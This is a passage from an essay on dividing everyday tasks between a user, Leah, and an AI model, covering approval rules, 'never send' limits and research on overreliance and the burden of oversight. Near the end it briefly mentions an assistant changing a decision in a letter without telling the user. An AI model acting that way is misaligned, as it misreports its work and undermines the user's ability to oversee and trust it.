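| Sell the car | Share | Tell buyers about the gearbox; ask before accepting an offer | A buyer could lose money |
| Choose home insurance | Share | She lists her needs, then sees every quote; ask before buying | The order of the list could steer her |
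| Give a new employee feedback | Share | She drafts and the assistant asks questions; never send | She is still learning to do this |
| Write the trustees' monthly report | Share | The assistant drafts three in four; ask before sending | She stays able to check it |
| Write to her sister | Keep | The assistant gives her sister's side if asked; never send | Her sister should hear from her |
| Ring her father | Keep | Reminder only | He wants to talk to her |
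| Decide whether to apply for a job in another city | Keep | She writes down her view and talks to a friend; then the assistant checks costs | It would change the rest of her life |

The plan should produce about four approval requests in the week, which is few enough for Leah to read. She has set "never" rules for the actions she is surest about, so she doesn't have to decide on them again when she is tired.

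Other people could reasonably divide the tasks differently. An experienced manager might let the assistant draft the feedback, and someone who doesn't care which insurer they use could leave that choice entirely to the assistant. Leah also needs to know which of her own tasks she can hand over on a bad day. If the trustees' report is due in ten minutes, she should let the assistant draft it even if it's her turn, but she can wait until tomorrow to write to her sister.

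Researchers have tested some parts of this plan but not the whole. The plan would fail if she spent more time managing it than the assistant saved her.

### Who can keep this up?

People often dislike being made to think. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people least liked the designs that most reduced blind agreement. When one of Chen and Gero's designs required longer requests, one participant padded them with strings of repeated letters and another pasted in text the AI had already written. These people were being paid to take part, whereas at home they could have switched the feature off.

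This is a strong argument against any practice that requires willpower several times a day. It is weaker against a "never" rule or a standing instruction to mention the gearbox, because a user sets up either one only once. For short messages, writing without AI may even be easier. Chen and Gero's participants found many of the designs harder work than writing with no AI.

A more serious worry is that people in unstable circumstances are the least able to limit their use of an assistant. In Zhi and colleagues' study, participants who had ten minutes did worse if they had to start without AI, and someone with two jobs may have only ten minutes for most tasks. Buçinca and colleagues also found that people who enjoy thinking gained more from cognitive forcing. General advice to slow down could therefore help the people who already have the most time and confidence, while making others feel guilty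 about using help they need. Someone trying to keep their home may gain far more agency from having a benefits form completed than from the practice of filling it in themselves.

It may also be unfair to ask users to do this work. Mitchell and colleagues argue that oversight falls almost entirely on users, who have hardly any of the tools they need to do it well. According to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), commercial agents often leave users to choose between constant prompts and an automatic reviewer they barely control. Users shouldn't have to search a letter for a decision that the assistant changed without telling them.

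But users will still have to do some of the work themselves, however good the software gets. Even if Leah's assistant had perfect warnings and settings, she would still have to decide whether to tell the buyer about the gearbox and what she wants to say to her sister.
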